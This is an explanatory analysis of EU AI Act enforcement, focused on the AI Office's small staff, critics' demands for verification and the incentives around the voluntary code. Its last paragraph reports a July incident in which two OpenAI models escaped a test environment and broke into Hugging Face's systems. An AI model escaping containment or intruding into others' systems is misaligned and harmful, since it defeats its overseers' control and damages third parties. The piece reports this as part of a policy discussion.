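Some critics think the more serious weakness is that too few people enforce the Act. The unit in charge of the new powers had 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In late September, the New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

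Three civil society groups wrote an open letter to EU leaders in November, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the EU needs the capacity to verify companies' claims about, for example, test results and computing power, because the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models.

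A staff shortage at the AI Office would weaken the code as well as the law. In the earlier example, the company signs because refusing would cost it €5 million. If the AI Office were too busy to send half of the extra questions, and half as likely to penalise a weak alternative, refusing would cost only €3 million. The company would then save money by not signing, even though the code's label and content were the same.

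In reply, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) lists outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts, a new lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and whistleblowers and other companies, who can report violations through online tools. It does not give the size of the AI Office's staff. In the Digital Omnibus, the EU's lawmakers required that the office receive adequate resources, but made this subject to the normal budget procedure.

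Outside experts and whistleblowers can help the AI Office find problems without hiring more staff, but the experts are advisers and cannot replace investigators who work on a case for months. Requests for information are a better answer to the critics. They take the AI Office little effort to send, and a company that ignores one or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. With penalties that high, even a small office may get honest paperwork. It will have more trouble with claims it can check only by testing a model itself, which include many of the most important safety claims.

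On current evidence, the critics are probably right that capacity matters more than the label for the basic duties, because those duties are binding whatever the Commission calls the code. The coming year will partly test this. The code was still voluntary when the new powers took effect in August 2026, so the label cannot explain any improvement in the reports that companies submit after that date. Any improvement might instead come from enforcement or from the summer's incidents, which gave every developer a reason to be more careful.

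In one of those incidents, in July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, but they might not have been enough anyway, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Neither more staff nor a different label for the code would change that exemption.
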